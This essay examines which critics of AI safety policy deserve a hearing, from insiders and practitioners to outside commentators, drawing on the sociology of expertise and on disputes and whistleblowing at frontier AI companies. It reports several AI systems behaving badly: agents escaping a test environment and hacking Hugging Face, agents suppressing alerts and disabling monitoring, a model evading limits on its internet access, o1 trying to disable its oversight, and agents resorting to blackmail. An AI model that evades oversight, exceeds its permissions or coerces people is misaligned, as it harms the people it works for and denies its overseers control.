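# Practitioner Critics and Outside Commentators in AI Safety Policy

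## Who counts as a practitioner, an insider and an outsider

AI safety policy is the set of rules by which companies and governments try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some critics of those rules, or of the lack of them, build or test AI systems for a living, and some work for the companies they criticise. Others do neither, such as journalists, campaigners, and parents who hold a chatbot responsible for a child's death. People arguing about AI often end up arguing about which of these critics deserve a hearing, and then confuse three questions: whether a criticism is right, whether anyone believes it, and whether it changes anything. The answers can differ, since a government can ignore a correct warning or write a mistaken one into law.

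A model is the program at the core of a modern AI system. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, over huge amounts of text or practice tasks, until its output improves. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether by the public or by the developer's own staff. Evaluation means running the model on set tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

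Things can go wrong well before a product reaches a customer, and rules that apply only on the day of release would not have covered two such incidents at OpenAI. In July 2026 about 700 of the company's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Later a model still in training got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down, as Globes reported in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

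### What policy covers

So policy has to mean more than law. It covers a company's own rules, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages the risks of advanced models. It also covers technical standards, which are published specifications that a firm can choose to meet, and statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act. Finally, it covers agreements that governments make with each other or with companies, such as the deal Google signed with the Pentagon in 2026.

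A critic can succeed at one of these levels without changing anything at another. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. The firm already held a certificate for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which shows that an organisation has processes for governing AI. The EU AI Act instead sets duties for each system, covering what the system must log, how the developer must document it, and what the developer must disclose. The certificate does not by itself satisfy the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the startup's engineers had not learned from it what the Act would require of their product. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call this the "last mile" problem. After rules pass from legislatures and standards bodies into company policies, someone still has to change the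 code.

### Two separate properties

A practitioner builds, trains, tests or attacks AI systems as regular work, regardless of employer. An insider is a current or recent employee of the organisation under criticism. People tend to confuse the two because the best-known critics are often both.

Alex Turner is both a practitioner and an insider. He spent more than two years at Google DeepMind working on alignment, which means making AI systems do what humans intend. He resigned in July 2026 over the Pentagon deal, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Investigators at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, are practitioners but not insiders. They examined the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, and NDTV reports that they found the 700 agents belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had coordinated in secret.

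People tend to forget insiders who aren't practitioners, such as company lawyers. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, is close to that example. He has a law degree from Yale and joined the company as head of policy planning, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. He then led transparency work on the safety team, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Globes adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He is a borderline case, and a reader could fairly call him a practitioner, but writing up test results is a different job from running the tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Nolan (2025) describes as a former governance researcher at OpenAI, is a similar case. He told Fortune magazine that nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term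 risks had left, which he could notice without having trained a model, though it helped to have worked there.

Rob Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and criticizes AI companies on it. He is an example of someone with neither property, a group listed in the table as outside commentators.

| | Insider | Not an insider |
|---|---|---|
| **Practitioner** | Lab researcher: Alex Turner, on Google | Independent auditor or tester: METR, on OpenAI |
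| **Not a practitioner** | Company lawyer or policy employee: David Robinson, on OpenAI | Outside commentator, such as a journalist or bereaved parent: Rob Wiblin, on Anthropic |

The word "on" in each cell matters because a person is an insider only in relation to a particular organisation. Turner told NDTV that OpenAI "has been very bad for the world", but he had not worked there, so on that subject he is an independent practitioner. His quarrel with Google was over the terms of a contract, on which alignment research gives him no special authority.

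People also change roles. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage led an OpenAI team working on policy questions until October 2024 and left with plans to become an "industry-independent" voice. Jan Leike left OpenAI the same year, publicly criticised its safety culture, and joined its rival Anthropic, where he became co-lead of a research team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Leike is now an insider at Anthropic, but his inside knowledge of OpenAI dates from 2024. What counts as "recent" is a judgement call, but two years is probably too long, because companies replace their best models within months.

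Critics can stay at the companies they criticize. In November 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, relayed an Axios report that staff at both companies feared the newest internal models there.

Some people don't fit well in any cell. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, recently joined OpenAI's board, so he has a position in the company but isn't an employee. OpenAI has also brought in evaluators whom Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded". The categories also fit experts from other fields badly. Robinson wants AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of fields such as nuclear power, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. But an engineer who has spent thirty years designing backup systems for reactors would be in the bottom right cell, the same one as the podcast host.

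### Practice, independence, or both

The argument over who should be heard is much older than AI. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, a classic of the sociology of knowledge, Merton (1972) described two rival doctrines. The Insider doctrine is that members of a group have privileged access to certain knowledge that outsiders cannot reach. The Outsider doctrine is that detachment lets a person see clearly. Merton had race, sex and religion in mind, but both doctrines also have followers in AI.

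The AI version of the first is that sound criticism needs hands-on work. Little, in *Effective AI Assessment Requires Real Experience*, complains that AI's critics often have no experience of the technology, and that they reinforce one another's doubts while practitioners quietly get the results that the critics call impossible. Danilo Campos, in a passage that Willison (2023) posted on his blog, warned about the cost: critics who call AI useless lose everyone who has found it useful, and they take the credibility of better criticism down with them. That seems right as far as it goes. But Little and Campos are mostly talking about *using* AI tools, which is a far lower bar than training a model or running an evaluation. Any journalist with a subscription can clear it. (The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a finer cut, between being able to do a field's work and being able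 to talk it fluently.)

Being a practitioner doesn't make someone right, because practitioners disagree sharply with each other. Turner often points out that in 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in the field, compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both are practitioners, and either Ng or Turner is badly wrong about the danger.

Others hold that independence matters more. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes policy meetings where people apologise before they voice a doubt, and where people who use vocabulary from elsewhere mark themselves as outsiders. He worries that a shared language limits in advance what people can argue about, so that a question about corporate power sounds "political" while a question about superintelligence sounds like engineering. Salvaggio is a borderline case, an artist who probes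 AI systems for glitches. From that work he concluded in October 2025 that the machines were fragile and hopelessly stupid. Nine months later several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face. His judgement of the technology has held up poorly, but his complaint about the meetings doesn't depend on it.

Insiders have handicaps, and some admit to them. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the startup he was studying. He and Papakyriakopoulos list the known hazards of that position: assumptions that a person absorbs on the job and stops noticing, the strain of holding two roles at once, and worries about confidentiality and career. Partly for that reason, they brought in an outside researcher to help run their workshop. Robinson describes a more mundane handicap, lack of time. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he wrote that he could have stayed at OpenAI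 and fought for changes, but that he and his colleagues were so busy with their current work that they had little time for anything fundamental.

The last position is that the two kinds of critic do different jobs. Merton ended up close to this view. He argued that any doctrine resting on a single affiliation is unstable, since everybody has several, and he turned to what insiders and outsiders gain from exchange with each other. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin divides the work among four groups: staff object from within, investigative journalists dig up facts, well-informed people explain what a company did wrong, and advocates make sure it gets attention.

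Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos offer some evidence for this view. They took 14 requirements from the EU AI Act and had the startup's developers rate them and suggest ways to meet them. The developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. But an outside checker presumably needs the verification requirements most, so a company that left the choice to its engineers might build better software and become harder to inspect. The evidence is weak, because the study covers one small firm that employed one of the two researchers. Still, the division of labour seems the most sensible of the three positions, though it gives no guidance when the practitioner and the outsider contradict each other, which is when people most want to know whom to believe.

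### Telling whether a critic changed anything

Political scientists have struggled for decades to measure influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) starts from a definition of influence as a causal link between what someone wants and what happens. Causation is hard to establish, but four kinds of evidence can help: timing, a documented route from critic to decision, matching text in the final rule, and comparison with a similar case where the critic was absent.

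Timing is the easiest evidence of a critic's influence to find, and the weakest. Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's decision to shelve the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model came close enough together for Constantin to report both in one short article, but the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, which is reason enough to hold it back. Often a single event prompts both the criticism and the decision. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that several chief executives called for a slowdown within days of the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. By then, however, the whole industry had spent weeks reading about Hugging Face. And when dozens of people criticise a company every week, some critic will have spoken shortly before any decision it makes.

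A documented route is better, such as a meeting, a letter, a draft with comments, or an official who names the person who changed her mind. Dür warns that such records nearly always have gaps, because much lobbying happens behind closed doors, and that a missing link doesn't prove that nothing happened. Interviews fill these gaps badly because lobbyists like to claim success and decision-makers like to deny being swayed.

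Matching text means comparing what the critic asked for with what the final rule contains. An unusual phrase or numerical threshold that appears in both is strong evidence of the critic's influence, but a shared wish for "transparency" is hardly any evidence, because many others wanted it too. The test can also miss influence, because the final text will not show that a critic stopped a bad clause from getting worse.

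Comparison comes closest to showing whether lobbying caused an outcome, because it helps estimate what would have happened without it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it includes organisations that hardly lobbied, to see how far groups get what they want without trying. But a group that stays silent may still have influence. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate the farm lobby's reaction. He recommends combining methods, since tracing the process tends to understate influence and comparing outcomes with what groups wanted tends to overstate it.

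In late 2026, for example, critics harshly criticized a draft federal bill that had leaked after Anthropic circulated it privately. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and any stop order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have stripped US states of several powers over AI companies, and one loosely worded clause seemed meant to take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states.

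The timing is consistent with the critics having influenced Anthropic, and Amodei's public response to them is some evidence of a route. But he attributed the problem to communication, and nothing on record shows whether commentators, legislators or Anthropic's own employees moved the company. The promised rewrite would give the critics part of what they wanted by letting states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. When Wiblin wrote, it left states no power to halt training or deployment, which he cared about most. Wiblin is also a campaigner who wants his listeners to believe that pressure works, and Dür cautions against relying on campaigners' accounts of their own influence. A comparison would require a similar bill that a company had circulated without a leak, and outsiders would have a hard time finding one.

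## What hands-on work teaches a critic, and what can be learned without it

People who say that only practitioners can criticise AI well have a serious argument. Doing a job teaches skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. A critic who has only read about the job will miss this knowledge without realising it. The best-known evidence for it comes from a study of physicists trying to copy a laser.

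### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser, which ran at a much higher gas pressure than anyone else had managed. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their physicists, then visited the North American laboratories that had taught them, to trace who had learned what from whom. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with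 a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

Collins gave a good example of what the written accounts left out in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire between the laser's big capacitor and its top electrode has to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current) and the laser won't fire. Physicists who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which seemed the sensible place for it, and built something that looked like a laser but didn't work.

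Some of the failures may have happened because the inventors withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but never lets anyone else do it. In 1974 Collins wrote that some physicists found the early articles more misleading than helpful, though by 2021 he remembered the journals as containing very good information. If the articles were bad, the study shows less about tacit knowledge than people usually think.

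But secrecy can't be the only explanation, because the builders didn't understand their own machines. One had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group tried to do this and found it impossible. A second group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So practitioners can pass on false beliefs about their work along with the skill.

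Collins showed that people need contact with practitioners to build a device like the TEA laser, but a critic usually isn't trying to build one. Anyone could tell whether a TEA laser worked, since its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. A critic without tacit knowledge runs a real risk when saying what can't be done. Before the first TEA laser ran, its inventors had received written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work.

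### The AI versions

Philip Agre earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes a field that judged ideas by whether a program ran. Its members told critics, however scholarly, that they had missed some basic point. Critics who disliked how AI researchers defined "planning" could define it differently, and would get a hearing once they had a working system. Agre attributes this attitude to the early researchers' experience rather than to bad faith. They had stayed up many nights getting machines to do things no machine had done before, and arguments about whether the machine was "really" reasoning didn't address that experience.

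Agre wanted a critical technical practice whose practitioners would have a split identity, with "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique (quoted in Northeastern University Library's *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*). Masis (2025) writes in *Making AI Philosophical Again* that Agre saw AI as philosophy in mathematical form, shaped by metaphors and assumptions from its history.

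Agre's experience also complicates the view that practice must come first, though. As a graduate student he had absorbed the field's habits so thoroughly that he took every text for a description of a mechanism, and so could not read non-technical literature above a popular level. Every thesis topic he tried seemed to lead back to a published solution. To get out of this he spent about two years writing down small events from his own life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed up. He came to think that people don't act from plans in the way AI programs did. As Agre admits, his account of the field may look like common sense to someone who has never worked in it. An outsider could have seen easily what took him years to work out, but probably couldn't have turned it into a program, which was what his colleagues were willing to look at.

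Frontier developers base their version of the argument on access to large models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons why an organisation worried about dangerous AI should build it. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as "debate", in which models argue against each other in front of a judge, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it. The company also warned that researchers who reason without empirical work may fix on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It admitted that its approach might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

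This argument is also Anthropic's justification for existing, which is a reason to check it. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out such a check. Its author collected 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model score how far each one's main result depended on access to the most capable models of its day. The language model could score 477 of them:

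| What the main result needed | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or one behind the frontier | 307 | 64.4% |
| A weaker model would do, but better ones strengthened the result | 157 | 32.9% |
| A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

One contribution in the middle row tested whether AI agents would resort to blackmail. It included some of the best models of 2025, but DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, also blackmailed in 79% of trials in the main scenario. Anthropic's case looks stronger in some areas than in others. The share of work that needed a frontier model rises to 7.3% among the most cited quarter and to 8.9% in research on monitoring and controlling models that might try to escape supervision, but none of the 43 theoretical papers needed one.

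A cautious reader might not rely on the exact numbers, because the author labelled only ten papers by hand and the language model's labels matched on five.

None of those ten fell in the bottom row, so nobody has checked by hand the category that the conclusion depends on. The collection also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where most research that requires frontier models would be done. And a model that lagged behind the frontier in 2025 would have beaten every model available in 2022. Somebody had to build better models before outsiders could study them, so the figures don't show that safety research would have done as well if AI had stopped improving. They do suggest that a critic who doesn't work at a frontier developer could do most of the kind of safety research that gets published.

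### Newton against Marcus

Willison shared Danilo Campos's complaint that critics who call AI useless lose the people who use it. A year later, Casey Newton, the journalist who runs the newsletter Platformer, based a taxonomy of critics on roughly the same idea.

Newton had just attended a conference in Berkeley with engineers, safety researchers and academics when he wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* for Platformer. He divided critics into an external camp, which holds that AI "is fake and sucks", and an internal camp of people who work on AI or study it, which holds that it is real and dangerous. As evidence that AI is real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure, and uses ranging from detecting tuberculosis to restoring a patient's lost voice.

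Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who had said that AI would "soon flame out". Marcus regularly published questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer the ones that had stumped its predecessors. Newton argued that sceptics fixate on what AI does badly while practitioners keep extending what it can do.

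The labels fit the two men badly. Newton is a journalist, while Marcus sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016, so if practice confers authority, Marcus had more than Newton. But Marcus wrote in his reply that he almost never feels the need to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. He may still test them, but Campos's users would hold that sort of remark against him.

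Marcus replied within a day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He argued that passing old questions proved little, because the companies had presumably trained newer models on the published examples. The better test was whether a model had stopped making that class of mistake. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had listed GPT-3's troubles with causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and Marcus said that nobody had robustly solved any of them. He also rejected the choice between calling AI fake and calling it dangerous, since a stupid system can still produce propaganda or help to aim a weapon. He denied thinking that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, would never arrive, but he thought it would come later and need new ideas.

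Others also disliked the division into two camps. Benjamin Riley, an educator, counted at least nine groups of AI sceptics, according to Willison (2024). Willison, a programmer who uses the tools constantly, accepted his place among the "technical" sceptics, who try to understand what AI can do and enjoy finding out where it fails.

The critic Paris Marx criticised Newton's judgement. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* reports that in 2021 Newton wondered whether people who doubted cryptocurrency had simply reached an age when they no longer wanted to understand new technology. By January 2024 he said he deeply regretted having kept an open mind about crypto. Marx thinks technology journalists are too close to the companies they cover and pick up their language. Many of crypto's believers had hands-on experience, but outsiders who had never written a line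 of its code judged it better than they did.

Marx also called AGI little more than a science-fiction dream, and saw ample reason to think people were exaggerating what generative AI could do. This part of the argument has held up poorly. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The attack on Hugging Face came a year later. The business did not collapse either, and OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

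Marcus's narrower claim is harder to settle. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns", and he was arguing about what more data and computing power could do by themselves. The companies then put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and trained models to reason at length before answering. Marcus had told Newton that if generative AI did improve, it would probably be because something else had been added, so he can claim to have allowed for this. But someone who planned around diminishing returns in 2024 would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

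Marcus did better on reliability. He and Newton agreed that nobody could guarantee an honest or harmless system, and two years later OpenAI was still shelving a model over failed safety tests. Marcus also wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason to start preparing immediately, and he called for a global treaty. His advice would have served a government quite well even if it ignored his forecast.

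I don't think

 a model can do this, a critic says, and within months a newer one can. That seems to be where the sceptics mostly went wrong, and building experience has little to do with it. A failure that Marcus found in 2020 was a real failure in 2020. Checking whether it persists takes a subscription, some fresh variations on the old question and the patience to repeat the exercise with every new model.

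### Learning to talk like a physicist

Collins himself came to doubt that outsiders must do a field's work to understand it. He and his colleague Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language and reasoning, which a person can gain through long conversation with its members without being able to do the work.

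Collins was a good test subject himself, because he had followed the physicists who hunt for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, since 1972, when he drove around North America to visit laboratories, but had never done their work. For a test that he and his colleagues reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions about the field, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine researchers from the field then read both sets of answers without names and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

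The experiment was very small, with nine judges and one sociologist, and a person can pass for a physicist without being right about physics. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone who hasn't done the work can't follow the argument. Learning to follow it took him more than thirty years of conversation with physicists who were willing to talk to him. Others have learned faster under pressure, as AIDS treatment activists did with the science of drug trials. A critic of frontier AI needs the same kind of access, and employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may not be able to give it.

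The laser study also suggests a limit to what someone without hands-on experience can teach. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on *Collins*, a web page about his work, Collins reports that no scientist managed to build the laser when the informant was a "middle man", someone who could talk about the laser but hadn't built one. So a fluent commentator might be good at explaining a dispute about AI to a minister but poor at teaching the minister's staff to run an evaluation.

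### Dreyfus and the chess players

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s and didn't write programs, is the outside critic of AI whose claims have been tested the longest. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1965, and published the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He said that AI researchers succeeded early on simple problems, then stalled, but kept describing each small step as progress towards human intelligence. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

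Dreyfus's explanation was close to Collins's argument about lasers, applied to machines. The programs of the time followed explicit rules for handling symbols. He said people rely on bodily skill, a sense of what matters in a situation, and a background of understanding that they can't state as rules. If so, no programmer can write the rules down, and a program made of rules will fail outside tidy, artificial problems.

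Much of Dreyfus's criticism held up. Programs with handwritten rules were brittle, and decades of attempts to spell out common sense failed. The systems that eventually worked learn from examples instead. Agre reached a similar complaint about planning from inside the same university, and he drew on Martin Heidegger, the philosopher Dreyfus had relied on. But the success of learning systems also counts against Dreyfus if he meant that no computer could ever do these things, which is a reasonable reading of his title.

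Later programs undermined Dreyfus's argument about chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus correctly pointed out that the programs of 1965 played badly. He explained that good players focus on the promising part of the board, whereas a program has to count out moves, and the number of positions multiplies with every move it looks ahead. In 1967 Mac Hack, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus in a game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second.

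Dreyfus maintained that he had only described the programs of 1965, and Simon's forecast was off by thirty years, a larger error than any Dreyfus made about timing. Dreyfus's mistake was to assume that anything that plays chess well must play the way people do. Someone who was building chess programs, and could watch them improve as they searched deeper, was perhaps less likely to make that mistake.

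Seymour Papert, a leader of the MIT laboratory, answered in 1968 with a memo called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He attacked Dreyfus's technical errors, and one of his favourites was the suggestion that a digital computer couldn't move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots were playing table tennis by the 1980s. Other researchers avoided Dreyfus. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who later became a critic of AI himself, recalled being the only member of the AI community seen eating lunch with Dreyfus.

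Papert was right about many of the details, but Dreyfus's complaint about rules still held up. Dreyfus and Marcus were both better at identifying what was wrong with a method than at predicting what engineers would fail to do. Two people are a small sample, and Simon shows that practitioners can make terrible forecasts too. But it seems reasonable to give more weight to an outsider's diagnosis of a method than to an outsider's prediction that something will never be done.

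### Whether builders are experts on danger

Tacit knowledge is specific to particular tasks. An engineer who has trained many models will have a feel for why a training run goes wrong. It is much less obvious that this gives her a feel for whether a future model will resist its operators or how an army will use it.

Collins ran into a version of this problem with gravitational-wave detectors in 1972. He could see who had succeeded in building a laser, but not who had built a working detector, because physicists disagreed about whether there were waves to detect. They therefore couldn't agree on whether a detector that found nothing was broken or working. Repeating the experiment didn't settle this, since they also disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition. Arguments about AI catastrophe look more like the detector case than the laser case, because no one has seen the catastrophe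 and practitioners haven't had the chance to learn from getting it wrong. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that even predicting how AI systems would behave in the near future was very difficult, and that predicting the safety of later systems seemed harder.

People can learn about smaller dangers from experience. Those who attack and test models see them misbehave every week, and outsiders can run many of these tests themselves. So hands-on work can build expertise about a risk if the work consists of looking for that risk, but only a minority of people who build AI do this.

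In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is among the most basic in the literature on AI risk. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such concepts. Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent.

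The survey can't show that reading more would make experts worry more, because people who already worry have more reason to read. Vocabulary is also a problem, as it was in Salvaggio's policy meetings, because an engineer might have had the idea of "instrumental convergence" without knowing one community's name for it. And 111 people can't represent a field of many thousands. But the survey makes it hard to treat a builder's lack of concern as an informed judgment of the arguments, when about four in five respondents hadn't heard of one of the main ones.

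### Critics who believe the advertising

Outsiders who don't know what a product can do may rely on the company selling it for information. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, criticized what he called "criti-hype", in which critics accept a company's boasts about its technology but call it terrible instead of wonderful. His examples included Shoshana Zuboff's writing on "surveillance capitalism" and the film *The Social Dilemma*, both of which credit technology companies with great power to steer what people do. Vinsel thought the evidence for that power was weak, and that advertisers, the companies' customers, were the people most likely to welcome claims about it. Meanwhile, duller but better documented problems received too little attention.

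Marx makes nearly the same charge against people who warn about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Marx argues that by accepting that it is coming, they push regulation in a direction that suits the industry, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted the idea when legislators took an interest after ChatGPT's release. Karpf argues more mildly, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. Newton's list of AI's achievements gives some support to the claim about hype. Marx says that many of the stories on it don't show what Newton took from them, and Newton's stated source for one of them, a bank's claim to have halved its customers' losses to scams, was the bank.

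But Vinsel's charge is easy to overuse. A critic has to know the true figure to call a claim exaggerated, and Marx's dismissal of AI's prospects was based on no more testing than the enthusiasm he was attacking. A company can also have a commercial interest in a true claim. Newton's most alarming example came from a document OpenAI had published about its own model, o1, which had tried to disable its oversight in 5% of trials of one scenario. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had run the test, but a reader on the lookout for criti-hype might still have dismissed the result as OpenAI's marketing.

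## How facts held inside AI companies reach the public

Outsiders could argue about o1's behaviour in Apollo's test because OpenAI had published the result. Most of what happens inside a frontier developer stays private, which gives employees a second advantage over other critics. This advantage comes from access and has little to do with skill, so an office manager who has read an incident report knows something that the best outside researcher doesn't.

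Staff see new models months before customers do, and some that customers will never get. They see internal test results that published safety reports leave out. They also hear about incidents. In early October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and some employees must have known before that. Staff may also know that an executive overrode someone's warning. Outsiders have the most trouble learning this kind of fact, because testing a model doesn't show who objected to the way the company trained it.

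Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, and 20 House Democrats repeated the account in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led it, had written to OpenAI before, but in its reply of 31 August the company did not mention the warnings that the Times reported.

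### The routes out and where they fail

A company can publish the facts itself. This is the best route when it works, because the company has the logs and the right to release them. OpenAI, for example, published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack. But the company also decides what to leave out. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what its researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

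A company's honest disclosures can also be used against it in a lawsuit, which may discourage other companies from making them. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He cited the company's own disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report in which OpenAI had found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

An internal complaint may fix the problem, but the public learns of it only if someone uncovers it later. Complaining can also harm the person who does it. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had written a memo about weaknesses in its security. By his account, which Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI alleged that he had leaked information, but he said he had only shared a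 harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

An employee can also report to a regulator, who may be able to demand documents and keep the employee's name secret. This works only if the law gives the regulator grounds to act and protects the employee from punishment.

An employee can also talk to a reporter anonymously. Readers then learn facts the company wanted to keep private, but they can't assess the source, and the company starts looking for the leaker. On 1 September 2026 the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its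 security team suspected three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it hadn't fired them for speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) points out that the company was no more specific than that. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and Korbak says that talking to METR, which had contracted Greenblatt to help with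 the Hugging Face investigation, was his job. Wang says the company told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, while OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers may no longer have the messages that would clear them.

Whoever is right, other employees now have to guess which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not neutral, but at least some employees probably do feel that way.

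The last route is a public statement, often made when someone leaves the company. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he was leaving, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation that September got far more attention. Such statements reveal who is worried, but often very little about what the person saw, because a duty of confidentiality usually continues after the job ends.

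### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn

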